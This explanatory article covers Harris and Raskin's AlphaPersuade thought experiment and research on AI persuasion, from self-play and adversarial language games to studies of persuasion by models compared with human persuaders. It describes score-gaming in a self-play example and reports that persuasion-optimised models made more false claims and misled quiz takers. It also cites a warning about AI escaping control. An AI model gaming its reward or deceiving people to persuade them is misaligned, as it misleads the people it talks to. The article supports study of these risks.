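# AlphaPersuade: Harris and Raskin's thought experiment of an AI that learns persuasion by playing against itself

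## What Harris and Raskin proposed

AlphaPersuade is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence that learns to persuade by practising on itself. Aza Raskin described it in March 2023 in "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk he gave with Tristan Harris. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built programs that mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against copies of themselves. Raskin imagined applying the same method to conversation. Two copies of a language model (a program that generates text) would each try to get the other to praise something, and training would reward the copy that did better. He said that developers could already build such a system, and that it would become more persuasive than any known human.

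### The talk

The broadcaster Lester Holt introduced Harris as a former Google design ethicist in the 2023 interview *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences, tech experts warn*. In 2018 Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, to warn technology leaders and policymakers about social media, according to *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (How I Built This, 2024). Raskin, his co-founder, also works on using AI to decode animal communication. In early 2023 they were best known for *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about what social media does to its users.

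Harris and Raskin turned to AI after people inside the AI labs called them in January 2023, as Harris recalled in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said they then interviewed "the top 100 people in AI" and turned the results into a presentation. They took it to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the podcast page for the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023).

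The surviving version of the talk is from 9 March 2023, before OpenAI launched GPT-4. According to the notes to the video, the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), it was given at a private gathering in San Francisco of technologists and decision-makers with some influence over large language models. Steve Wozniak of Apple introduced the speakers. The Center released the talk as a podcast on 24 March and as a video on 5 April, and the video has since had more than three million views.

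In the talk, Harris called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, meaning the algorithms that choose which post or clip a person sees next. Engineers set those algorithms to maximise engagement, and Harris said this caused addiction, polarisation and a weakened democracy, though nobody had intended it. "Second contact" is with generative models, which produce text, images and speech. Raskin's mnemonic for the two was "curation AI" followed by "creation AI". Harris argued that if a fairly simple technology with a slightly wrong objective did that much damage, a far more capable one released under the same competitive pressure could do worse.

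Harris and Raskin discussed persuasion in the talk well before they introduced AlphaPersuade. Raskin predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that people would still hold office but whoever had more computing power would win. He pictured bots that build relationships with voters over years to sway them in one direction. Later Harris listed harms to expect from second contact, including automated hacking, blackmail, scams and tailored religions. Raskin then singled out one more, AlphaPersuade.

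### How a program learns by playing itself

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. In self-play, the program plays a game against copies of itself, and the score depends on who wins. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, to predict the moves of human experts, and only then improved it with reinforcement learning through self-play.

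Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the human games and started from random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop. A neural network takes in the board position and puts out two things: a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. Before each move a search procedure runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network, and returns a better set of move probabilities, *π*. The program plays both sides in this way to the end. The rules of Go then fix the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to shrink this quantity:

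*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term falls as the network gets better at predicting the winner. The second falls as its move probabilities get closer to those of the search. The third penalises large parameters to keep the network from memorising its games. The adjusted network then plays the next round, and the process repeats.

The opponent is always a copy of the learner, so it gets stronger as the learner does. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program learns from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself". After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The research paper also describes a second network of the same design, which DeepMind trained to imitate human experts. That network predicted expert moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating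 it within a day of training. This comparison matters especially for Raskin's idea because a program that copies people may inherit their limits, whereas AlphaGo Zero found through self-play corner sequences that no professional had played.

AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Raskin told his audience that AlphaGo had played itself at Go "44 million times in a couple of hours". That number is wrong and probably comes from AlphaZero, which played 44 million training games of chess, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The table compares that paper's numbers with those for AlphaGo Zero, and with the figure for the earlier AlphaGo in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*.

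| Program | Game | Games against itself | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, before Zero | Go | 30 million | several months |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 4.9 million | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero | chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero | shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

Even for chess, "a couple of hours" is too short. At the average pace of that run, two hours would yield about 10 million games. The gap is wider for Go. DeepMind's full evaluation, published a year later as *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), gives a training time of 13 days. This doesn't weaken Raskin's argument much, because he only needed self-play to be fast by human standards. It was, at least for a company that could use 5,000 of its own specialised chips to generate games.

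### The game

In The Singju Post's transcript, Raskin describes AlphaPersuade as a game between two players. Each receives a secret topic and trains to get the other to say positive things about it, and "whoever gets the other person to do it most wins." To play well, he said, a player has to model what the opponent is trying to make it say and work out how to persuade the opponent. He called this "completely possible with today's technology" and "really terrifying stuff".

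Suppose two copies of a language model each draw a topic, one bicycles and the other ferries, and then talk to each other. The bicycle copy gains points when its opponent says something positive about cycling and loses points when it praises ferries itself. It might ask about the other's commute, flatter it, or make a small concession in the hope of a larger one. If it notices early that its opponent keeps steering the conversation towards harbours, it can guess why and stop going along. At the end, a person or a program counts the positive remarks to decide the winner. Reinforcement learning then makes the winner's way of talking more likely, and the two copies draw new topics.

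Each copy is thus both persuader and persuadee. As in Go, one copy's win is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Raskin gave no further rules, such as how long a conversation lasts, who does the counting, or whether a player may lie or offer to trade compliments.

### The race to intimacy

The scenario also needs someone to release the persuasive program, which would harm nobody if it stayed on a laboratory computer. Harris and Raskin found a motive in the business model of social media, where companies had competed for attention in what the two call a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". They argued that with chatbots, companies would compete for closeness. In this "race to intimacy", each company would try to supply the one agent with which a person has their main intimate relationship.

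Harris gave the example of Replika, whose chatbots act as a friend who is always available. He also pointed to Snapchat, which had just put a chatbot at the top of its users' friends lists. The chatbot would still answer after their human friends had gone to bed. He said none of this was illegal under "19th century laws".

Raskin said that companies would deploy AlphaPersuade and "AlphaFlirt" in this race. He used the name AlphaFlirt once and gave no rules for it. By analogy, it would learn seduction the way AlphaPersuade learns persuasion.

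AlphaPersuade does what its developers trained it to do, for a company that wants it done, so the scenario doesn't require an AI with aims of its own. Harris and Raskin said explicitly that they had not come to discuss what they called the "AGI apocalypse", in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) outgrows human abilities, improves itself and pursues a badly worded goal with disastrous results for everyone. Raskin called that "a significant and real concern" and moved on, although Harris had opened the talk with a survey of AI researchers on human extinction. In keeping with their narrower worry, they wanted companies to slow the public deployment of large language models, and said they did not want to stop research.

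### The argument, premise by premise

Raskin told AlphaPersuade as a story and did not number its steps. Set out as an argument, it has five.

1. *Self-play produced superhuman Go.* For this to support anything about conversation, the success must have come from self-play itself and not from conveniences peculiar to board games. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, and used it to simulate future positions and to score finished games. DeepMind suggested that the method might master any game of perfect information, meaning one in which both players see everything. A game with secret topics is not of that kind.

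2. *Persuasion can be made into a game with a score.* This needs a judge that can count positive remarks reliably, without human help, over a very large number of conversations. It also needs the count to track persuasion. A player can say something nice about bicycles without thinking any better of them.

3. *The technology of March 2023 was enough.* Language models of that date had to hold a conversation well enough for one side to outplay the other, and to improve from the result. Raskin had prepared the ground earlier in the talk. He said that GPT models had acquired theory of mind, the ability to model what someone else is thinking, and by November 2022 had it at almost the level of a nine-year-old. He also cited work in which a model generated its own training data and kept whatever raised its test scores.

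4. *So the result would persuade better than any known human.* This is the conclusion of the first three steps, and it needs something that none of them supplies. A Go program that beats its copies can sit down opposite a champion and play the same game. AlphaPersuade would train against a language model and then face people, so its skill has to carry over from one kind of persuadee to the other. There must also be room above the best human persuaders, as there turned out to be above the best Go players.

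5. *Companies competing for intimacy would deploy it.* Here the argument needs persuasive skill to help a company win and keep users. It needs the gain to outweigh the risk of scandal, lawsuits or new regulation as well, and it needs competitors who cannot agree among themselves to hold back.

The first four steps concern what engineers can build, and the fifth concerns what firms would do with it. Either part could be wrong even if the other is right. A highly persuasive chatbot might come from training that doesn't involve self-play, and the fifth step would then matter just as much.

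### After 2023

Both speakers have since returned to parts of the idea, but not to all of it together. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), a listener asked whether AI might level off at the intelligence of the cleverest person whose work it had trained on. Raskin said that programs like AlphaGo had discovered strategies no human had found by playing themselves enormous numbers of times, which was one reason to expect no such ceiling. He was using the first premise again, but to support a claim about intelligence in general, and he did not mention persuasion.

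Harris was still making the argument about intimacy in 2025. According to the episode summary for The Prof G Pod's *The AI Dilemma* (2025), he warned that the makers of AI companions are racing to "hack human attachment", with worse consequences for young people than the competition for their attention had.

The larger change is which danger comes first. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, recorded in 2026, Raskin described companies automating their programmers and then their researchers, until AI improves AI in an "explosion of intelligence" that he expects to escape control. This is close to the scenario he had set aside in San Francisco three years earlier.

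## Whether self-play could teach persuasion

AlphaPersuade assumes that developers can turn persuasion into a game with a score, and that the language models of March 2023 were good enough to learn from playing it. Raskin's game has a less exact score than Go because it counts what a player says. Persuasion is a change in what a person believes, and most persuaders also want to change what the person does. But people often say things they don't believe, as when a customer agrees that an offer sounds interesting just to get off the phone.

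### A worked example

In an exactly scored version of the game between the bicycle copy and the ferry copy, each copy speaks six times. A copy's score is the number of positive remarks its opponent makes about its topic, minus the number it makes about the opponent's topic. The table shows three games the pair might play at different points in training.

| Point in training | What happens | Praise for bicycles | Praise for ferries | Bicycle copy's score |
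|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The bicycle copy asks about the other's commute and argues that cycling is cheap | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Later | The bicycle copy ends every turn by asking the other to repeat its last point, "to check that we understand each other" | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| Later still | Neither copy praises anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The early game looks like persuasion. In the later one, the bicycle copy exploits the fact that developers train chatbots to follow instructions. It asks the ferry copy to repeat six compliments to the bicycle, and the ferry copy does. Reinforcement learning would make this trick more common, since it wins by a wider margin than honest argument. But a person would find the request odd, and repeating a sentence about cycling wouldn't change their mind about it.

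The ferry copy can learn the same trick, and can also learn to refuse. But the safest response to any trick is never to praise the other topic. A copy's score is *a* − *b*, where *a* is the number of positive remarks it draws out of its opponent and *b* is the number it makes itself. A copy that never praises the other topic has *b* = 0, so its score cannot fall below zero. When both copies play this way, every game is a draw and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. A training run that worked perfectly could therefore produce two models that have learned nothing about changing minds.

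A designer could patch the rules, for instance by taking points off for evasion or for repeating the opponent's words. Each patch gives the judge more to do, since it has to recognise evasion, sarcasm and insincere praise across millions of conversations. If the judge is a language model, it has quirks that the players can exploit. The game might still teach something useful, but a high score would be weak evidence of persuasive skill until someone tested the winner on people.

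### Games with a hidden word

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) describes Adversarial Taboo, a language game that has an exact winner but doesn't involve opinions. One player, the attacker, receives a secret word such as "banana" and wins by getting the other player, the defender, to say it in conversation. The defender gets one guess at the word and wins if it is correct. If neither player has won after ten turns, the game is a tie. A program can determine the result by searching the text for the word, though the researchers still needed two language models to reject sentences that were ungrammatical or off topic.

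Yao and colleagues wrote strategies for both sides and improved them in turn. In the simplest version, the attacker asks questions, and the defender replies with phrases that DocQA, a reading-comprehension model, picks from Wikipedia. The team ran five games for each of 563 words.

| Attacker | Defender | Attacker wins | Defender wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the word | Has no defence | 99.5% | none | 0.5% |
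| Asks directly about the word | Guesses when confident of an answer | 39.7% | 59.9% | 0.4% |
| Asks about related things | Guesses when confident of an answer | 70.8% | 26.1% | 3.1% |
| Asks about related things | Holds back its best answer and pools clues over several turns | 55.7% | 28.5% | 15.8% |

Each improvement on one side hurt the other, which is the kind of escalation that drives self-play, but the researchers designed every improvement themselves.

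They also tested attackers against chatbots that talk freely. One attacker, which learned from the replies of the chatbot it was attacking, won 50.9% of its games against a chatbot called ConceptFlow but only 16.3% against DialoGPT, whose replies were more varied. A similar attacker that had learned from human replies on Reddit won about 30% against either, so learning from the target's own replies helped only against ConceptFlow, the more predictable of the two.

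Finally, Yao and colleagues tested an attacker on people. Its lines were Reddit posts whose original replies had contained the secret word. It won 60% of 50 games against people who didn't know they were playing, and 46% of 50 against people who knew the rules. That gap is only seven games, so it could easily be chance. The same attacker did worse against chatbots, winning 37% of its games against an undefended ConceptFlow and 29.3% against an undefended DialoGPT. Results against programs can therefore mislead in either direction. Moreover, getting a person to say a word like "banana" doesn't change their mind about anything.

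Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, had models learn Adversarial Taboo by playing it. They stated the objective as

max over *μ*, min over *ν*, of E[*R*(*τ*)]

Here *μ* is the attacker's strategy, *ν* is the defender's, *τ* is one complete conversation and *R*(*τ*) is the attacker's reward for it. E is the average over the conversations the two strategies produce. The attacker tries to maximize this average. The defender's reward is −*R*(*τ*), so the game is zero-sum and the defender tries to minimize the same average.

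The open models in the experiment, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, could not reliably follow the rules. So Cheng and colleagues first had GPT-4 play both sides, one game for each of 30,000 common words, and trained the smaller models to imitate whichever side won. The smaller models then went through three rounds of self-play. The researchers penalised each model for straying far from its previous version, and mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve its general language ability.

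Cheng and colleagues report a gain mainly in reasoning. LLaMA-2's average over eight benchmarks, most of them tests of reasoning, rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after the imitation stage and to 52.6 after the third round of self-play. The models also won more often against GPT-4 with each round. The researchers warned that their models might have learned to bluff or cheat. Their conclusion that language models were getting closer to their "AlphaGo Zero moment" seems too strong. Self-play did make the models better at a language game, but the benchmark average rose by only a few points, training began with imitation of GPT-4, and the researchers report no games against people.

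OpenAI has tested models with a very similar game, MakeMeSay. As in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, one model has to steer a conversation so that another model says a codeword. The first model fails if the other works out what the codeword is.

Raskin was probably right that a well-equipped laboratory could have built his game in March 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI launched days after the talk, could follow the rules of Adversarial Taboo well enough to teach them to other models. But these experiments give little reason to think that the resulting AI would have been great at persuading people.

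### Copies are not people

Self-play suits Go because Go is a two-player zero-sum game. In such games, the closer a player comes to an equilibrium strategy, the less any opponent can gain against it on average, however unfamiliar the opponent's style. AlphaGo Zero therefore did not need to practise on humans. Raskin's game is also zero-sum, but this guarantee would not cover a person chatting with the finished AlphaPersuade, because that person would not be playing the game. They would have no secret topic, would lose no points by agreeing, and could close the window at any time.

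Experiments with bargaining programs show one way that practice between copies can go wrong. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to divide objects by negotiating in English. When both programs learned from playing each other, their language drifted away from human language. The score rewarded good deals, and two programs can reach a deal in a code that no person would understand. The researchers solved this by letting only one program learn and keeping the other as a fixed imitation of human negotiators.

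Diplomacy, a board game about persuading people, is a better test. Seven players negotiate alliances and then all move at once. In 2021 researchers at Facebook used self-play, with no human data, to train an agent for a version without talking. The agent became superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game its strategy fitted badly with those of agents that had learned from human games. When several players can cooperate, they can settle on many different sets of habits, and self-play may find one that people don't share.

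The company's next agent, Cicero, did talk. Shi, who helped to build it, explains in *Persuasion for Social Good* (2025) that its developers split the work between a planner and a language model because it is hard to control what a language model writes in a long conversation. The planner, which they trained with reinforcement learning, chose the moves. The language model turned the moves into messages and summarised the other players' replies for the planner. Cicero, the most successful persuader to come out of this line of work, took second place in an online tournament. Its language model had learned to talk from messages between human players, and the developers kept the planner close to human styles of play.

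This objection would be much weaker if skill learned on one simulated listener carried over to others. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that some of it does. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to argue for claims on controversial topics to a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. The listener chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the persuader got more reward the further the listener moved towards the claim. The listener did not learn, so this was not self-play. Cheng and You then tested the persuader on two other models. The table gives the average movement over three rounds of conversation, in steps on the seven-point scale.

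| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The persuader had evidently learned more than the quirks of one listener, although the gain against Qwen2.5-7B was tiny. But all the listeners were language models. The 45 people Cheng and You recruited only read transcripts and judged whether the simulated listener had changed its position in a reasonable way. The models probably learned from much the same kinds of text, yet before the persuader was trained, it moved Mistral-7B six times as far as Llama-3.1-8B. People may differ from both models by more than the models differ from each other.

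One remedy is to practise on more varied listeners. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built a game in which a prosecutor presents evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The simulated court revises its belief by a rule that the researchers choose. One such rule, from behavioural economics, is

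P(guilty | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | guilty)ᵝ × P(guilty)ᵅ

When *α* and *β* both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard account of rational belief change. Raising *α* above 1 makes the court give too much weight to its earlier opinion, and lowering *β* below 1 makes it give too little to the evidence. Small models that trained against a mixture of such courts shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that trained only against rational ones, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. This variety may well help a persuader cope with people, but the GPT-5-mini result doesn't show that, because GPT-5-mini is also a language model.

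### Training on human reactions

The alternative is to learn from people directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this on a large scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), collecting 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK. Most participants talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured the persuasive effect against a control group that had no such conversation.

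A rating is still a self-report, but it reflects belief much more closely than a compliment in a game does. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, though politeness towards a chatbot is unlikely to have lasted that long.

The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicts from an unfinished conversation how far a reply will move the person's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. For open models, this selection added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. In Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, the smallest open model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o. For frontier models, the most capable commercial systems,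 selection added an average of only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

They also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but that added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Raskin's analogy with Go holds up fairly well here, because learning from results worked better than imitation, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. The reward model also has a role similar to that of *v*, AlphaGo Zero's estimate of who will win.

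The study gives less support to the fear of an AI that knows exactly what will persuade each person. Giving the models information about the person, such as age, party and reasons for their opinion, increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. The number of fact-checkable claims mattered more, with each additional claim associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values.

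Many of those claims were false. The reward model made the open models more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The difference in accuracy was larger between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different post-training from OpenAI. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. The false claims do not seem to have caused the gains in persuasiveness, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, it made less accurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of accurate ones.

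To measure the techniques' combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues examined conversations that used the most effective model, prompt, post-training and personalisation together. The persuasive effect averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a typical conversation, and was 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate. None of this required self-play, and it was not the limit of what AI could do. By 2026, AI was out-persuading even elite debaters in the contests that Import AI (2026) describes.

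The reward model only chose among drafts and left the persuading model unchanged. A developer could go further, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, and train the persuading model on the replies that the reward model rates highest. The reward model would then be the judge that Raskin's game lacks. But a persuader trained extensively against a fixed reward model would probably find replies that the model overrates, much as the bicycle copy found that its opponent would repeat compliments. The developer would need new conversations with people to keep the reward model accurate.

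The 56,283 conversations used to train the reward model took more than 8,000 hours of people's time, at nine minutes each. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. The same number of conversations would take about 735,000 hours, and each would produce one noisy rating rather than the exact result of a Go game. Paying participants £10 an hour would cost around £7 million. Most academic groups couldn't afford that, but a large AI company could, and such companies already train chatbots on a cheaper human signal, their users' approval.

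## How persuasive AI has proved against people

Raskin predicted that AlphaPersuade would persuade better than any known human. Researchers have had no such system to test, but they have compared ordinary language models with human persuaders. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take an online quiz of ten questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, each with two possible answers. About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted about every question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker picked the answer they had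 argued for.

Quiz takers picked the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. Most of this lead came from deception. People who worked alone already got 70.2% of the questions right, so a persuader arguing for the correct answer could improve their scores only a little. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with humans.

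A later version of the paper includes a second experiment, with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. This experiment had no human persuaders, so the researchers used those from the first, on the question types that both experiments shared. The table shows how often quiz takers picked the answer that the persuader argued for.

| AI persuader | Argues for | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | the correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
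| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | the incorrect answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | the correct answer | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | the incorrect answer | 34.7% | 28.2% |

DeepSeek's lead on correct answers could be chance, so it clearly beat the humans only at misleading people.

AI's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about one point with each further question, which would leave it about four points ahead at the tenth. Nearly all the decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, after they had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, but human persuaders saw no such drop.

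The humans in this contest were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to try hard, so beating them is far from beating the best human persuaders known. Other early results were less favourable to AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

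### Experiments on voters

Political preferences are harder to shift than quiz answers, and in 2025 Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments on them in *Nature*. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed that candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Science in Poland.

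These effects are small, but according to the same report they are roughly four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In Canada, in the week before the 2025 federal election, the effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States. It fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from citing facts and data. The largest shifts, of more than ten points, came in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most people there had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump.

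According to Nature Asia, the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so concealment doesn't explain the result. But Lin and colleagues compared AI with advertising, which can't respond to what a person says, not with a human canvasser having the same conversation.

### Against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. With support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, they ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Some figures in the paper's November 2026 revision differ from those in the June version.

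In the first three experiments, persuadees rated their agreement with a position on one of ten UK policy issues, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. A program assigned each person on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was then online, or a control conversation with an AI about something non-political. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI. This may not have mattered much, because in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages were about as persuasive with an AI label as with a human one, though these were single messages and not conversations.

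The AI persuaders were general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. They were instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. The human persuaders came from four groups.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of the public, recruited online | 8.2 |
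| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The experts had an incentive to do well because they competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The elite debaters were effective persuaders, too. AI's persuasive effect averaged 13.9 points over the first two experiments, which implies an effect of roughly 9 points for the debaters.

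Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. None of the 318 estimates for laypeople and debaters exceeded AI's. (Debaters who took part in two experiments count twice.) Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's skill precisely, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate skill from luck. They estimated that the standard deviation of skill within a group was about 0.7 points. If that is right, a debater would have to be more than six standard deviations better than the average debater to match AI.

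That is strong evidence about people like those in the experiment, but Raskin said "any known human". Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts persuasion as superhuman only if it surpasses that of people like Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. No one like that took part, and a typed chat with an anonymous stranger would have removed much of what made Clinton and Zhou persuasive.

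### Persuasion by volume

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between elite debaters and the AI that had beaten them. They gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against that AI, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also limited some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' speed and message length.

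Slowing the AI down was simple, but models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the target every day. If *E* is the debaters' average message length, *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed, and *M* is the AI's average length so far, the next target is

ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

If the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI had averaged 57 by the halfway point, the AI's next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring its final average back to 51.

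| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | less than 1 | n/a |

Even after coaching, the debaters were less persuasive than unconstrained AI, but they tied with AI that had to write as they did. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for constrained AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for claim density, unconstrained AI's lead over humans was 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

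The persuadees' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Constraining the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and of how well it understood them by about 7 points. They also found the constrained AI more human.

The evidence that claim density increases persuasion is still partly correlational. The constraint changed the AI's speed, message length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show that the claims alone made the difference. The number of claims did, however, predict persuasion better than the number of words. It is also unclear why more claims persuade. Each might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

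The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation, less than the total number of claims did, so claims didn't have to be true to persuade. People were also poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. In the quiz, people did start to discount an AI that had argued for answers they were sure were wrong, but a policy debate gives them fewer chances to notice errors.

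Liu and colleagues had suggested that a confident style was another reason for AI's advantage. In their quiz, Claude used more words like "completely" and "definitely" than humans did, and this seemed to account for part of its lead. Confident wording can't explain the later result, because the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments used such words less often than the humans. The humans in those experiments were also no more persuasive when they relied on telling stories, asking open questions and appealing to a persuadee's values than when they relied on facts.

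Raskin's analogy with Go suggests that AlphaPersuade would win by finding moves no human has thought of, as AlphaGo Zero did while placing one stone per turn, as human players do. The AI in these experiments, by contrast, wrote about five times as many words per turn as a debater and replied almost instantly, and without that advantage it was only as good as a coached expert. It also didn't learn through self-play. But a company that deploys a persuasive chatbot has no reason to slow it to human speed, so the practical threat doesn't depend on the AI having deeper insight into people.

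### Giving real money

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, gave reason to doubt that an information-heavy AI could change what people do. It found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. In one experiment, how much people felt they had learned strongly predicted changes in attitude but not in behaviour, and general information about the issue was the least effective strategy for getting people to act.

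Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used a different kind of information in their fourth experiment, on donations to Save the Children. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. They compared it with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, the people being persuaded decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

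People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than people in the control group. Those who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more, over three times the canvassers' effect. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

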